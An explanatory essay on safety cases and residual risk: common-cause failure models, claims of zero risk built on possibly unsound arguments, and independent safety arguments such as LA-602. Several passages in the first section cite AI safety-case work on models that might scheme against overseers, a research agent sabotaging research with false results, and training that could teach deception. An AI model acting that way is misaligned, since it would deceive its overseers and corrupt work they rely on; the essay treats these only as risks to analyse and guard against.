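# Residual risk, claims of zero risk, and safety cases built on immature theory

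## Precaution: how safeguards lower risk and why some remains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The evidence always has gaps, and a precautionary safety case counts them against the system. In practice, the developer bears the burden of proof for showing that the system is safe, and the analyst assigns unfavourable values to unknown quantities. Exposure stays small until evidence builds up, and the operator keeps some way to undo each step.

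British nuclear regulation has placed the burden of proof on the developer since 1965, when the industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale reactor fire. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the regulator sets goals, while the company that builds or runs the system chooses how to meet them and argues that its methods are sufficient. The more critical, novel and uncertain the system, the more detailed the argument and evidence should be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same division to the most capable AI models, with developers making the argument and reviewers assessing whether it is valid. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, a reviewer who finds a flaw in the argument does not have to prove that it would cause an accident.

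Nuclear risk analysts have an established practice for assuming unfavourable values. Following the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook, they normally model a component failure of unknown severity as catastrophic, meaning that the component needs repair or replacement before it works again. If a pump starts leaking oil slowly during a short test, the analyst extrapolates the leak over the whole time the pump would be needed in an accident, and counts a failure if the oil would run out. According to the handbook, such pessimism is reasonable when it makes no significant difference to the result. When it does, the analyst has to state the assumption openly. That seems right, since many pessimistic guesses together can hide which weakness matters most.

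Precaution in this sense differs from the precautionary principle of environmental law. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a rougher and stronger version, in which a decision-maker should not choose policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, and notes that people often offer it as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis. A safety case, by contrast, comes from a developer, concerns one system, and ends in a claim that somebody else can check. A developer can write a very cautious one even where no law mentions the principle, and governments can apply the principle to activities that have no safety case.

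### How safeguards work

The surest safeguard is to remove the hazard, the condition that could lead to harm. A factory that replaces a flammable solvent with water no longer has to show that sparks won't ignite the solvent. The usual obstacle is how much must be given up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that AI systems at the level of 2010 cannot cause a catastrophe, so a policy of building nothing stronger would be safe. They think hardly anyone would follow it, because the loss of performance (the "safety tax") would be too great.

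Where a hazard remains, engineers add a margin. The NRC's handbook gives the example of a pump that should deliver 600 gallons a minute but delivers only 500 because of vibration. If 500 is enough in an accident, the risk model does not count this as a failure, even though the pump no longer meets its licence requirement. The margin of 100 gallons a minute made up for the fault. A margin protects against errors of degree, such as reduced flow, but not against other faults, such as water going to the wrong place.

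Safeguards are layered so that each can catch what the others miss. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for an AI that contributes code to a system controlling a robot. The case has three lines of argument: the AI lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to work covertly against its overseers; code oversight will catch harmful code; and physical controls on the robot will prevent injury even if bad code gets through. The example still lacks evidence for part of the first argument, which is one reason to want the other two.

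Staged exposure limits how much can go wrong while people are learning. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and Hilton (2025) consider an AI research agent that is used inside a company and might sabotage research, for instance by producing false results. One of their four key claims is that the deployment context tolerates some errors. The other three claims can therefore be weaker, because the agent does not have to be honest every time. Expanding use in steps provides evidence at each step, but a small trial cannot reveal harms that appear only at scale.

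Recovery is the last resort, and it depends on noticing the failure in time. According to the NRC, leaks in a plant's compressed-air system are easy to recover from, partly because they are noisy, so operators hear them and bypass them. Analysts assign a lower probability to failed recovery when there is more time before damage occurs.

### Three layers, worked through

Suppose a plant has three protective layers, each of which fails one time in 100 when it is needed. An accident happens only if all three fail on the same occasion. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

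Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from something that disables all three at once, such as a technician who miscalibrates them on the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to calculate it is the beta-factor model, which splits each layer's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. Here Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, so the independent part is 0.009 and the shared part is 0.001. The chance that all three layers fail is then close to

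0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001 + 0.0000007,

or about one in a thousand. Sharing a tenth of the failures has made the system a thousand times worse, and the shared part accounts for nearly all of what remains. This changes which improvements are worth paying for.

| Design | All layers fail, if independent | All layers fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each failing 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
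| Four layers, each failing 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, each failing 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a fourth layer of the same kind barely reduces the risk that all the layers fail. Cutting β (the fraction of a layer's failures that disable every layer at once) from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces that risk by a factor of ten, as much as making every layer ten times more reliable.

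The beta-factor model is crude, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The NRC's handbook keeps it for cases where data are scarce or a simple method will do. The regulator's own plant models use the alpha-factor model, which estimates from failure records what fraction of failure events disable exactly one, two or three components. Writing those fractions as α₁, α₂ and α₃, the chance that all three components fail is

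(α₁Q)³ + 3/2 × (α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q.

The terms cover three separate failures, a shared failure of two layers plus a separate failure of the third, and a single cause that disables all three. If, for illustration, the fractions are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, a tenth of failures are still shared, but most of the shared ones leave one layer working. The total probability that all three fail is then about one in 2,400, which is lower than the beta-factor estimate but still about 400 times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

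The nuclear industry's modelling standard has analysts check whether safeguards share service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, or maintenance. Buying different equipment addresses only some of these. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pump packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps, whose different drives were supposed to let them back each other up. The NRC nonetheless advises its analysts not to model failures of this type explicitly, because the data are so thin that the added uncertainty would outweigh the benefit, and to treat them as an uncertainty in the evaluation instead. That choice is defensible, but it means that a known common cause of failure can be left out of the headline risk estimate.

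### Small risks, many times over

The risk per demand understates the total risk, because people use systems more than once. If each demand carries an independent probability p of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in n demands is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, roughly the risk left by the three layers, that chance is 9.5% over 100 demands and 63% over 1,000. To keep it under 1% over 100 demands, p has to be about 0.01%.

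A claim of acceptable risk means little without the number of exposures it covers. Vredenburgh finds the same gap in the precautionary principle. Each decision to deploy a slightly more advanced AI system may add too little risk to reach the principle's threshold, even though the whole series would clearly exceed it. The principle does not specify whether to judge each decision or the series, and she doubts that politicians will choose the series. A safety case can at least settle the question for its own system by including the permitted number of uses in its top-level claim, the statement about safety that the whole case is meant to establish.

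### What is left over

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are applied. Calculations like these include only some of it, namely known risk that somebody has decided to accept, such as the one in a thousand above.

A safety case leaves out hazards that nobody listed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a checklist of defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true. One item concerns "completeness claims", which state explicitly that a step in the argument works only if the developer has identified every relevant case. That assumption may still be false, but stating it shows reviewers what to check.

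Safeguards can also create hazards. Dung and Mai discuss representation engineering, in which researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and then adjust it. They worry that combining this with training could teach a model to deceive more effectively.

A safety case that was sound on the first day gradually becomes inaccurate as parts wear out and people find new uses for old systems. Buhl and colleagues address this drift with a separate claim that their agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment. Drift can go unnoticed for a long time. In Vredenburgh's example, banks' cash reserves shrank over decades of deregulation, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the system was close to a tipping point. Central banks now run stress tests to look for such weaknesses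 before a shock exposes them.

Common causes of failure also remain, and the hardest to see is a wrong theory. Safeguards may come from different makers and run on different power supplies while their designers all relied on the same account of how the system behaves. If that account is wrong, it is wrong for every layer at once. If there is a 1% chance that the theory behind three layers is mistaken, and each layer would then fail half the time, the chance that all three fail on a given demand is at least 0.01 × 0.5³, or about one in 800, however low their calculated failure rates are. Because the theory is either right on every demand or wrong on every demand, the chance of any accident over 100 demands is only about 1%, where the formula for independent risks would give nearly 12%. But if the theory is wrong, the operator should expect about a dozen accidents over those 100 demands. Adding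 layers designed on the same theory does not help much, but independent arguments for safety that rest on different theories might.

AI safety may already rely on safeguards that tend to fail together. Dung and Mai illustrate the problem with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, which is worse than a single technique that fails once in a hundred. They also compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using weaker systems to supervise stronger ones) share almost all their failure modes. All three rely on the same training pipeline and assume that judging an answer is easier than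 producing it. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if systems generalise from their training in dangerous ways, and researchers do not understand this generalisation well.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged which weaknesses the techniques share but did not measure how failures correlate, so the comparison does not give a value for β. Still, it gives little support for multiplying the techniques' failure rates together, and it supports their advice that a less reliable technique with different weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one with the same weaknesses.

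### When safety invites more exposure

A stronger objection to safeguards than that they are useless is that they can do net harm, because people who feel safer take more risk. A device that halves the risk per trip raises the number of accidents if people respond by making more than twice as many trips. Evidence from cars is mixed on whether people respond that strongly. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that changes in driver behaviour had cancelled almost all the benefit of US car-safety regulation. In a 2003 study of US seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the federal highway-safety agency had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took less care.

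Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn the worry into an argument against AI safety work itself. The full title, under which Cappelen and colleagues published the paper in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, adds the question "A Climb to Armageddon?" They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk. The chalk will not prevent the fall. It will only let her fall from higher up, so it would be wrong to hand it over. The AI version has four premises:

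- A safety failure will occur, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure.
- One should not do what one expects to make things worse.

Together, these claims imply that one should withhold the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to sterilising surgical instruments or to aircraft maintenance checklists, which do not obviously make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous over time.

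The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose a safeguard changes the probability of ever having a disaster from a to b, and multiplies the damage of that disaster by k. The safeguard lowers expected harm if b × k is less than a. A safeguard that cuts the probability tenfold therefore lowers expected harm as long as the damage grows less than tenfold. But if disaster is certain with or without the safeguard, a and b are both 1, and any increase in damage raises expected harm. The main disagreement is over whether safeguards can prevent a disaster or only postpone it.

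Cappelen and colleagues expect safeguards only to postpone disaster. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, whereas great damage can be done without it. And if the capacities for safety and harm grow together, a temporary imbalance between them will eventually be enough to cause a disaster. These are reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect, but they make failure certain only if the danger also keeps growing without limit, so that any imperfect safeguard eventually fails. If AI development stops or levels off, an imperfect safeguard may be enough. Cappelen and colleagues also concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to the level of AI capability at which a failure might cause that much damage. The argument therefore gives someone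 who thinks AI is already near that level no reason to withhold safeguards.

Other replies accept that a failure is coming but dispute what follows from it. One is that we can reduce the harm when it comes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation can make the timing of failures more variable, which raises the average damage if damage rises steeply with time. If damage grows with the square of time, for example, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average. But they allow that some measures both prevent failures and reduce their harm, like handles fixed to the rock that a falling climber can grab, and that these could be a great idea. Another reply is that the first disaster is the wrong thing to count. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving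 the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack bigger. They accept that cases of this kind are complicated.

The best reply seems to be that many safeguards do not work like chalk. A reader of Cappelen and colleagues, commenting on the forum LessWrong, objected that the central safety measure people argue for is a pause, which keeps the climber near the ground. The same holds for staged exposure and for any safety case that limits how far a system may be used. The third premise is false for such a system as long as its operators respect the limit. Another commenter conceded that the argument counts against his own proposed methods, but added that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method at all. If that is right, withholding the chalk does little to keep the climber low, because she is going up anyway. The argument still counts against safeguards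 that serve mainly to justify building something more powerful.

Deliberately withholding safety measures has its own problems. In a response to a related article by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein, Vredenburgh considers a regulator who leaves AI safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will rally support for a ban. Such a regulator would use the victims as a mere means to protect other people. The plan would also work only if the accident were severe enough to bring about the ban but not severe enough to threaten humanity, and nobody can ensure that.

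## Zero risk as a claim that holds only if its argument is sound

A safety report may conclude that an accident is almost impossible, or that it cannot happen at all, but the argument for either conclusion may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the reported risk is tiny. The *Journal of Risk Research* published their paper in 2010.

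Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound: its theories and its model are good enough for the purpose, and its calculations are correct. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one (written ¬A), so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", that turns the equation into

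P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

The report's one-in-a-billion figure is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. Analysts can reduce the difference between the two by allowing for mistakes in particular steps, for example by proving the same point in two ways. They cannot eliminate it, because allowing for the failure of the whole argument takes a further argument, which may also be wrong.

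Ord and colleagues put numbers into the formula. The argument looks very solid, so they give it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They also think the catastrophe unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and give that one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, the chance that the argument had been flawed would be about 99.9%.

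Correcting a risk estimate for the chance that its argument is unsound is worthwhile only when the reported probability is very low and the stakes are very high. If the reported probability is 10%, the correction might move it to 10.001%, which is too small a change to matter. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves serious thought, while the same extra chance of a house fire deserves little.

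### When the reported probability is zero

Some reports conclude that a catastrophe is completely impossible, which means that P(X|A) is zero. The formula then shrinks to

P(X) = P(X|¬A)P(¬A),

and this is above zero unless the argument is certain to be sound or the catastrophe is impossible even if it isn't. "No risk" therefore means "no risk if the argument is sound", and anyone who accepts such a claim still carries whatever risk comes with the argument's failure.

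That risk can be large when the underlying theory is immature, meaning that nobody has yet shown that it works in the conditions where the system will operate. Suppose a company argues that its new system cannot cause a certain harm. Reviewers find no mistake, but because the field is young, they estimate a 20% chance that the argument fails. If it fails, they think the harm has a 5% chance of happening. The risk is then 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, even though the company calculated zero. The table shows how the risk depends on these two estimates.

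| Chance that the argument fails | Risk if harm then has a 0.1% chance | Risk if harm then has a 5% chance | Risk if harm then has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

Probability theory offers a separate reason not to believe in zeros. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that nobody should give a statement a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone makes it false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The reason lies in Bayes' theorem, which tells us how to revise the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

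P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H) / P(E).

If the prior probability P(H) is zero, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability of zero whatever the evidence is. Suppose one engineer gives a hidden fault a probability of one in a million and another gives it zero. A test then produces a result that is a thousand times more likely if the fault exists than if it doesn't. The first engineer's probability rises to about one in a thousand. Two more independent results of the same strength raise it to about 50% and then 99.9%, while the second engineer's probability stays at zero. In Lindley's example, a person who gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese would be unmoved by an army of astronauts bringing some back.

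The claim that an accident X has zero probability if the safety argument A is sound, or P(X|A) = 0, does not break Cromwell's rule, because it is conditional. An engineer who remembers the condition can treat a near miss as evidence that the argument is unsound, and revise the risk upward. People who forget the condition and believe that P(X) itself is zero have to attribute every near miss to something other than a flaw in the argument.

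### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually divide their doubts into uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about its parameters, the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues think this is too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the background theory and slips in the calculation. They divide the ways an argument can fail into failures of theory, model and calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model applies the theory to the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and may leave out influences such as the pull of the other planets. The calculation then works out the probability of a collision.

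They ask only that a theory or model be adequate, meaning that it predicts what matters as precisely as the decision requires. Newtonian mechanics isn't strictly true, but it is adequate for many purposes, though not for the orbits of electrons. With T for adequate theories, M for an adequate model and C for correct calculations, the probability that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

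The probability that the model is good is conditional on the theory, because a model built on a bad theory is unlikely to be good. Ord and colleagues treat whether the calculation is correct as independent of both, since people can do correct sums with a bad model.

Splitting the argument into parts helps show where more work would be most useful. The invented company's 20% chance that its argument fails could come from an 85% chance that the theory is adequate, a 95% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 99% chance that the calculations are right. Multiplied together, these give about an 80% chance that the argument is sound. If the company removed all doubt about its calculations, the chance of failure would fall only from 20% to 19%. If it could instead raise its confidence in the theory to 99%, the chance of failure would fall to about 7%.

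Ord and colleagues' example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers had overlooked a reaction that supplied much of the explosion's energy. Their example of a failed theory is the estimate of the Earth's age by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Kelvin assumed that the Earth had started out uniformly hot and had been cooling ever since, as heat passed outward through solid rock. In such a body, the temperature gradient near the surface (how steeply temperature rises with depth) is inversely proportional to the square root of the age, so a gradient half as steep means an Earth four times as old. From a gradient of about 36°C per kilometre and a starting temperature of 3,900°C, Kelvin got an age between 24 million and 400 million years. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, eleven times the top of his range.

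*Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (*American Scientist*, 2007) rejects the usual explanation of Kelvin's error, also given by Ord and colleagues, that he could not have known about the heat from radioactive decay. Radioactive heat comes from the whole mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick, but in 100 million years conduction could bring heat to the surface from only the outer 100 kilometres or so. Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation would therefore have left his answer almost unchanged. *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (*GSA Today*, 2007) reaches the same conclusion.

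Kelvin's mistake was about the inside of the Earth. His former assistant John Perry saw this in 1894 and published it the next year, before anyone had discovered radioactivity. If the deep interior can flow, it carries heat upward much faster than solid rock conducts it, and the surface temperature gradient stays steep for far longer. With a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed fluid, the measured gradients would fit any age up to two or three billion years. Kelvin had evidence against a fluid interior, because Earth tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle are as rigid as steel. Perry answered that a material can be rigid over a short time and still flow over a very long one.

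Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is probably a better example of a failed model than of a failed theory, because Perry needed no new physics to correct it. The clear case of theory failure is Kelvin's estimate for the Sun. The only plausible source then known for the Sun's energy was gravitational energy from its formation, and Kelvin calculated that this could keep it shining for no more than 100 million years. The Sun actually runs on nuclear fusion, which he could not have discovered from the physics of his day, however carefully he applied it. The two estimates agreed, and American Scientist suggests that this made Kelvin more confident in both.

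Kelvin's range also shows why relying on unfavourable values is risky. It already covered the uncertainty in the gradient and in how well rock conducts heat, and with today's best values his method would still give between 24 million and 96 million years. Choosing pessimistic values for a model cannot correct for a process that the model leaves out. Ord and colleagues therefore say that conservative estimates are not enough for catastrophic risks.

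When friends in geology asked Perry to criticise Kelvin's calculation, he used to answer that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation". He was right about that, and he made progress only when he examined the assumptions behind the calculation.

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is the standard example of a calculation that went wrong. During the nine-month flight to Mars, the spacecraft fired its thrusters to slow its spinning flywheels, which changed its course slightly each time. Ground software gave the thrust data in pound-force seconds, but the navigators assumed newton-seconds, as the specification required. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how these small errors added up, with the thrusters firing 10 to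 14 times more often than the navigators expected because sunlight on the lopsided solar array kept turning the spacecraft. When the orbiter reached Mars in September 1999, it was about 170 kilometres too low. The lowest altitude it could survive was 80 kilometres, and later estimates put its closest approach at 57 kilometres.

The navigators had warnings, because they calculated the trajectory in three ways and the version that used only Doppler data (measurements of speed from the shift in radio frequency) kept putting the orbiter closer to Mars than the others. Nobody resolved the disagreement. NASA lists the navigation team's unfamiliarity with the spacecraft among the contributing causes. People who understand a system well are more likely to notice when a calculation that looks correct gives a strange result, so NASA's finding suggests that calculation errors aren't quite as independent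 of the model as Ord and colleagues assume.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues start their rough estimate of P(¬A) with the rate at which journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Between 1982 and 2002, 62% of retractions were for unintentional errors rather than misconduct.

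*Probing the Improbable* treats the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since some flaws go unnoticed. That seems right for the papers in the sample, but it is less clear that the rate applies to safety arguments. Biomedicine may be more error-prone than physics, as the paper acknowledges, and a safety report for a dangerous machine normally gets more attention than an ordinary paper. A commenter made the point about attention under *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about the paper by the security writer Bruce Schneier.

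Some of the evidence on calculation errors comes from hospitals, where drug doses take only simple sums and a patient's life can depend on the result. Across several studies, staff made some kind of error in about 5% of drug administrations, and 15–40% of those errors were in the dose, so roughly 1–2% of all doses were wrong. Ord and colleagues guess that risk analysts are more careful and have more time to check, but are not many orders of magnitude better, and they settle on a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation. At that rate, an argument with 100 such calculations has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one mistake, though many mistakes would not change the conclusion.

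In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in around 88% of them. Software errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A search routine in the standard Java libraries had a bug that appeared only with very large lists, and programmers took nine years to find it.

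All these studies appeared between 1998 and 2008, so they are a dated guide to present practice. They support the modest claim that anyone who puts a chance of failure well below one in a thousand needs special justification. Ord and colleagues think such justification is often possible. They recommend that others repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" tries to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. They expect these methods to cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude in many cases.

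None of the figures measures how often theories fail, which is a larger gap. Reviewers can catch a wrong unit by redoing the sum, but they will probably repeat a mistake in the theory behind a safety argument if they share that theory. The rate of arithmetic slips is therefore a poor guide to the biggest source of doubt when the theory is immature.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The same idea has long been discussed on LessWrong. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the probability an argument produces from the probability a person should hold after hearing it. He imagines a model that gives the incumbent in an election a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Political scientists get confused and programmers write bugs more often than one time in a billion, so his own confidence would be much lower. If the model has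 a one in a thousand chance of being worthless, and we would give the incumbent even odds without it, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 1 in 2,000.

Alexander concludes from this that a person who is 99% sure an argument is sound can let it lower the probability of its conclusion being false by a factor of about a hundred at most. The 1% chance that the argument fails leaves 1% of the original probability in place, however small a probability the argument itself gives. His most extreme example is a creationist calculation that the chance of a living cell assembling at random is one in 10 to the power of 4,478,296. He thinks the arithmetic is probably right. The failure is in what Ord and colleagues call the model, because the calculation's author took the result as the probability that life arose without God, when it applied only to life forming in one purely random way.

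Some forum users worry about the opposite mistake. In an exchange that opens with the words *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, one participant complained that people reject very low probabilities out of a general fear of overconfidence, without finding anything wrong with the reasoning. He had once given a probability of 0.001 in a much-disputed criminal case, then backed off under social pressure, although he knew the case in detail and still thought the number reasonable. He said that someone who had read about it for a few minutes should have given something like 0.1 or 0.3. His opponent doubted that anyone could judge a thousand such cases and be wrong only once, and added that he himself had just missed two of the ten test questions on which he was 96% sure.

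The disagreement was partly about which past judgements to compare a new one with. Another participant pointed out that he could say which of the first thousand odd numbers are prime, using a calculator, and make at most one mistake. Answers to questions of that kind deserve great confidence, and the skill is in telling such questions apart from disputed ones. An average error rate is therefore only a starting point for estimating P(¬A). The estimate should be lower for an argument that uses simple, well-tested principles, and higher for one that needs a theory nobody has tried under the same conditions.

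### Objections

By the formula, doubt about the argument raises the estimate exactly when P(X|¬A) is greater than P(X|A). A flawed argument could have overstated the risk, but Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported probability is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. Alexander explains that strong evidence moves our estimate far from what we would believe without the argument, and a flaw in that evidence moves it back towards that starting point.

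The reply has an exception, which Alexander points out himself. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works don't raise it. Someone may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anybody else. (He allows that most of Bob's chance could come from the possibility that the organisers declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways.) We started with the low probability rather than reaching it by argument. Ord and colleagues' "practically any value" is therefore slightly too broad. It holds for hazards that we would take seriously if we had no argument against them. The exception doesn't apply to a claim of exactly zero risk, because no probability is below zero.

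A related complaint is that an unsound argument may still have a true conclusion. One of Schneier's readers imagined publishing a paper to show that a pink unicorn won't impale him. Even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he said, his chance of impalement is not one in 10,000. He is right, and the formula is consistent with this. Everything else he knows about unicorns makes P(X|¬A), the chance of impalement if the paper's argument is unsound, tiny. The complaint does apply to people who treat the chance that an argument is flawed as the chance of disaster.

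The objection that nobody can know P(X|¬A) is harder to answer. Two more of Schneier's readers raised it, and one of them compared the method to the Drake equation, which is meant to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying mostly unknown factors. With asteroids or earthquakes, he argued, even a few observations limit what we can believe, but with a purely speculative danger we end as uncertain as we began. Ord and colleagues accept that the value is very hard to estimate. They instead decide how much risk would be acceptable and, because P(X) is at least P(X|¬A)P(¬A), work out how low P(X|¬A) would have to be. In the invented company's case, where the argument has a 20% chance of failing, keeping the risk under 1 in 10,000 requires the chance of harm to be below 1 in 2,000 even if the argument fails. The company can then explain why anyone should believe the chance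 is that low.

The objection answers a more limited question well. Working backwards doesn't measure the risk, and the comparison with the Drake equation would be fair if a regulator quoted the company's 1% as a finding. But people who take the reported zero at face value have also chosen a value for the unknown product, and they have less reason for their choice. The objection rules out precise estimates of the total risk, including reassuring ones.

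One objection is that the method could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. A reader of Schneier parodied the method with the "pencilet", a theory that all matter will turn into pencil if somebody drops a pencil fast enough. He assumed a one in 10,000 chance that physicists are wrong about this and, if they are, a one in ten chance that pencilets are real. With six billion lives at stake, he wrote, the expected deaths run into the millions, though his numbers give 60,000. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel.

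This reply works for pencils. The parody's large number comes from the one in ten, which has no basis, because a mistake in the physicists' argument would not be evidence for pencilets. But the reply depends on judging which mechanisms are plausible, and people make that judgement with the same background knowledge that may be wrong. The judgement is easy for pencils because people have dropped a great many of them. For a new kind of system that its builders understand poorly, anyone who treats the possible harms of using it and of not using it as equal has to give reasons.

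A final objection is that the argument applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may also be mistaken. They agree and calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported probabilities at face value. In their example, the risk is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is a tenth of their own figure but still a hundred times the reported one. Their reply succeeds, and it also applies to claims of zero risk. A person who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should still put the invented company's risk at 0.1%.

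## Independent safety arguments in nuclear and particle physics

One way to guard against an error in a safety argument is to add a second argument that would hold even if the first were wrong. Physicists have done this several times, because people worried that a few of their experiments might destroy the Earth. A second argument helps only to the extent that it would fail for different reasons from the first, which can be hard to judge.

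### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb could start nuclear reactions in the air and burn up the atmosphere. The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued against this possibility in a 1946 report, LA-602. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy in very hot air with the rate at which electrons would radiate it away as light, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses.

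Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately made the extreme assumption that nuclei react whenever they touch. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and it troubled them that it fell as the temperature rose, to only about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or some 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature, far more than any bomb then planned could heat. In so large a volume, light would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off extra energy, an effect called Compton scattering. The reaction would then die out after a few hundred metres.

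Compton scattering was a further reason to expect safety, but only a partly independent one. Both calculations compared an energy loss with the same assumed reaction rate, so both safety margins would shrink if nitrogen released energy much faster than assumed.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that there was a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled. They warned that even a fire that went out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

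LA-602 gave no probability of disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 that could yield such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", that it was far too large, and that the analysis ruled out ignition so firmly that no meaningful probability could come from it. Bethe's answer addresses the risk if the analysis is sound, but the doubts in LA-602 were about whether it was sound.

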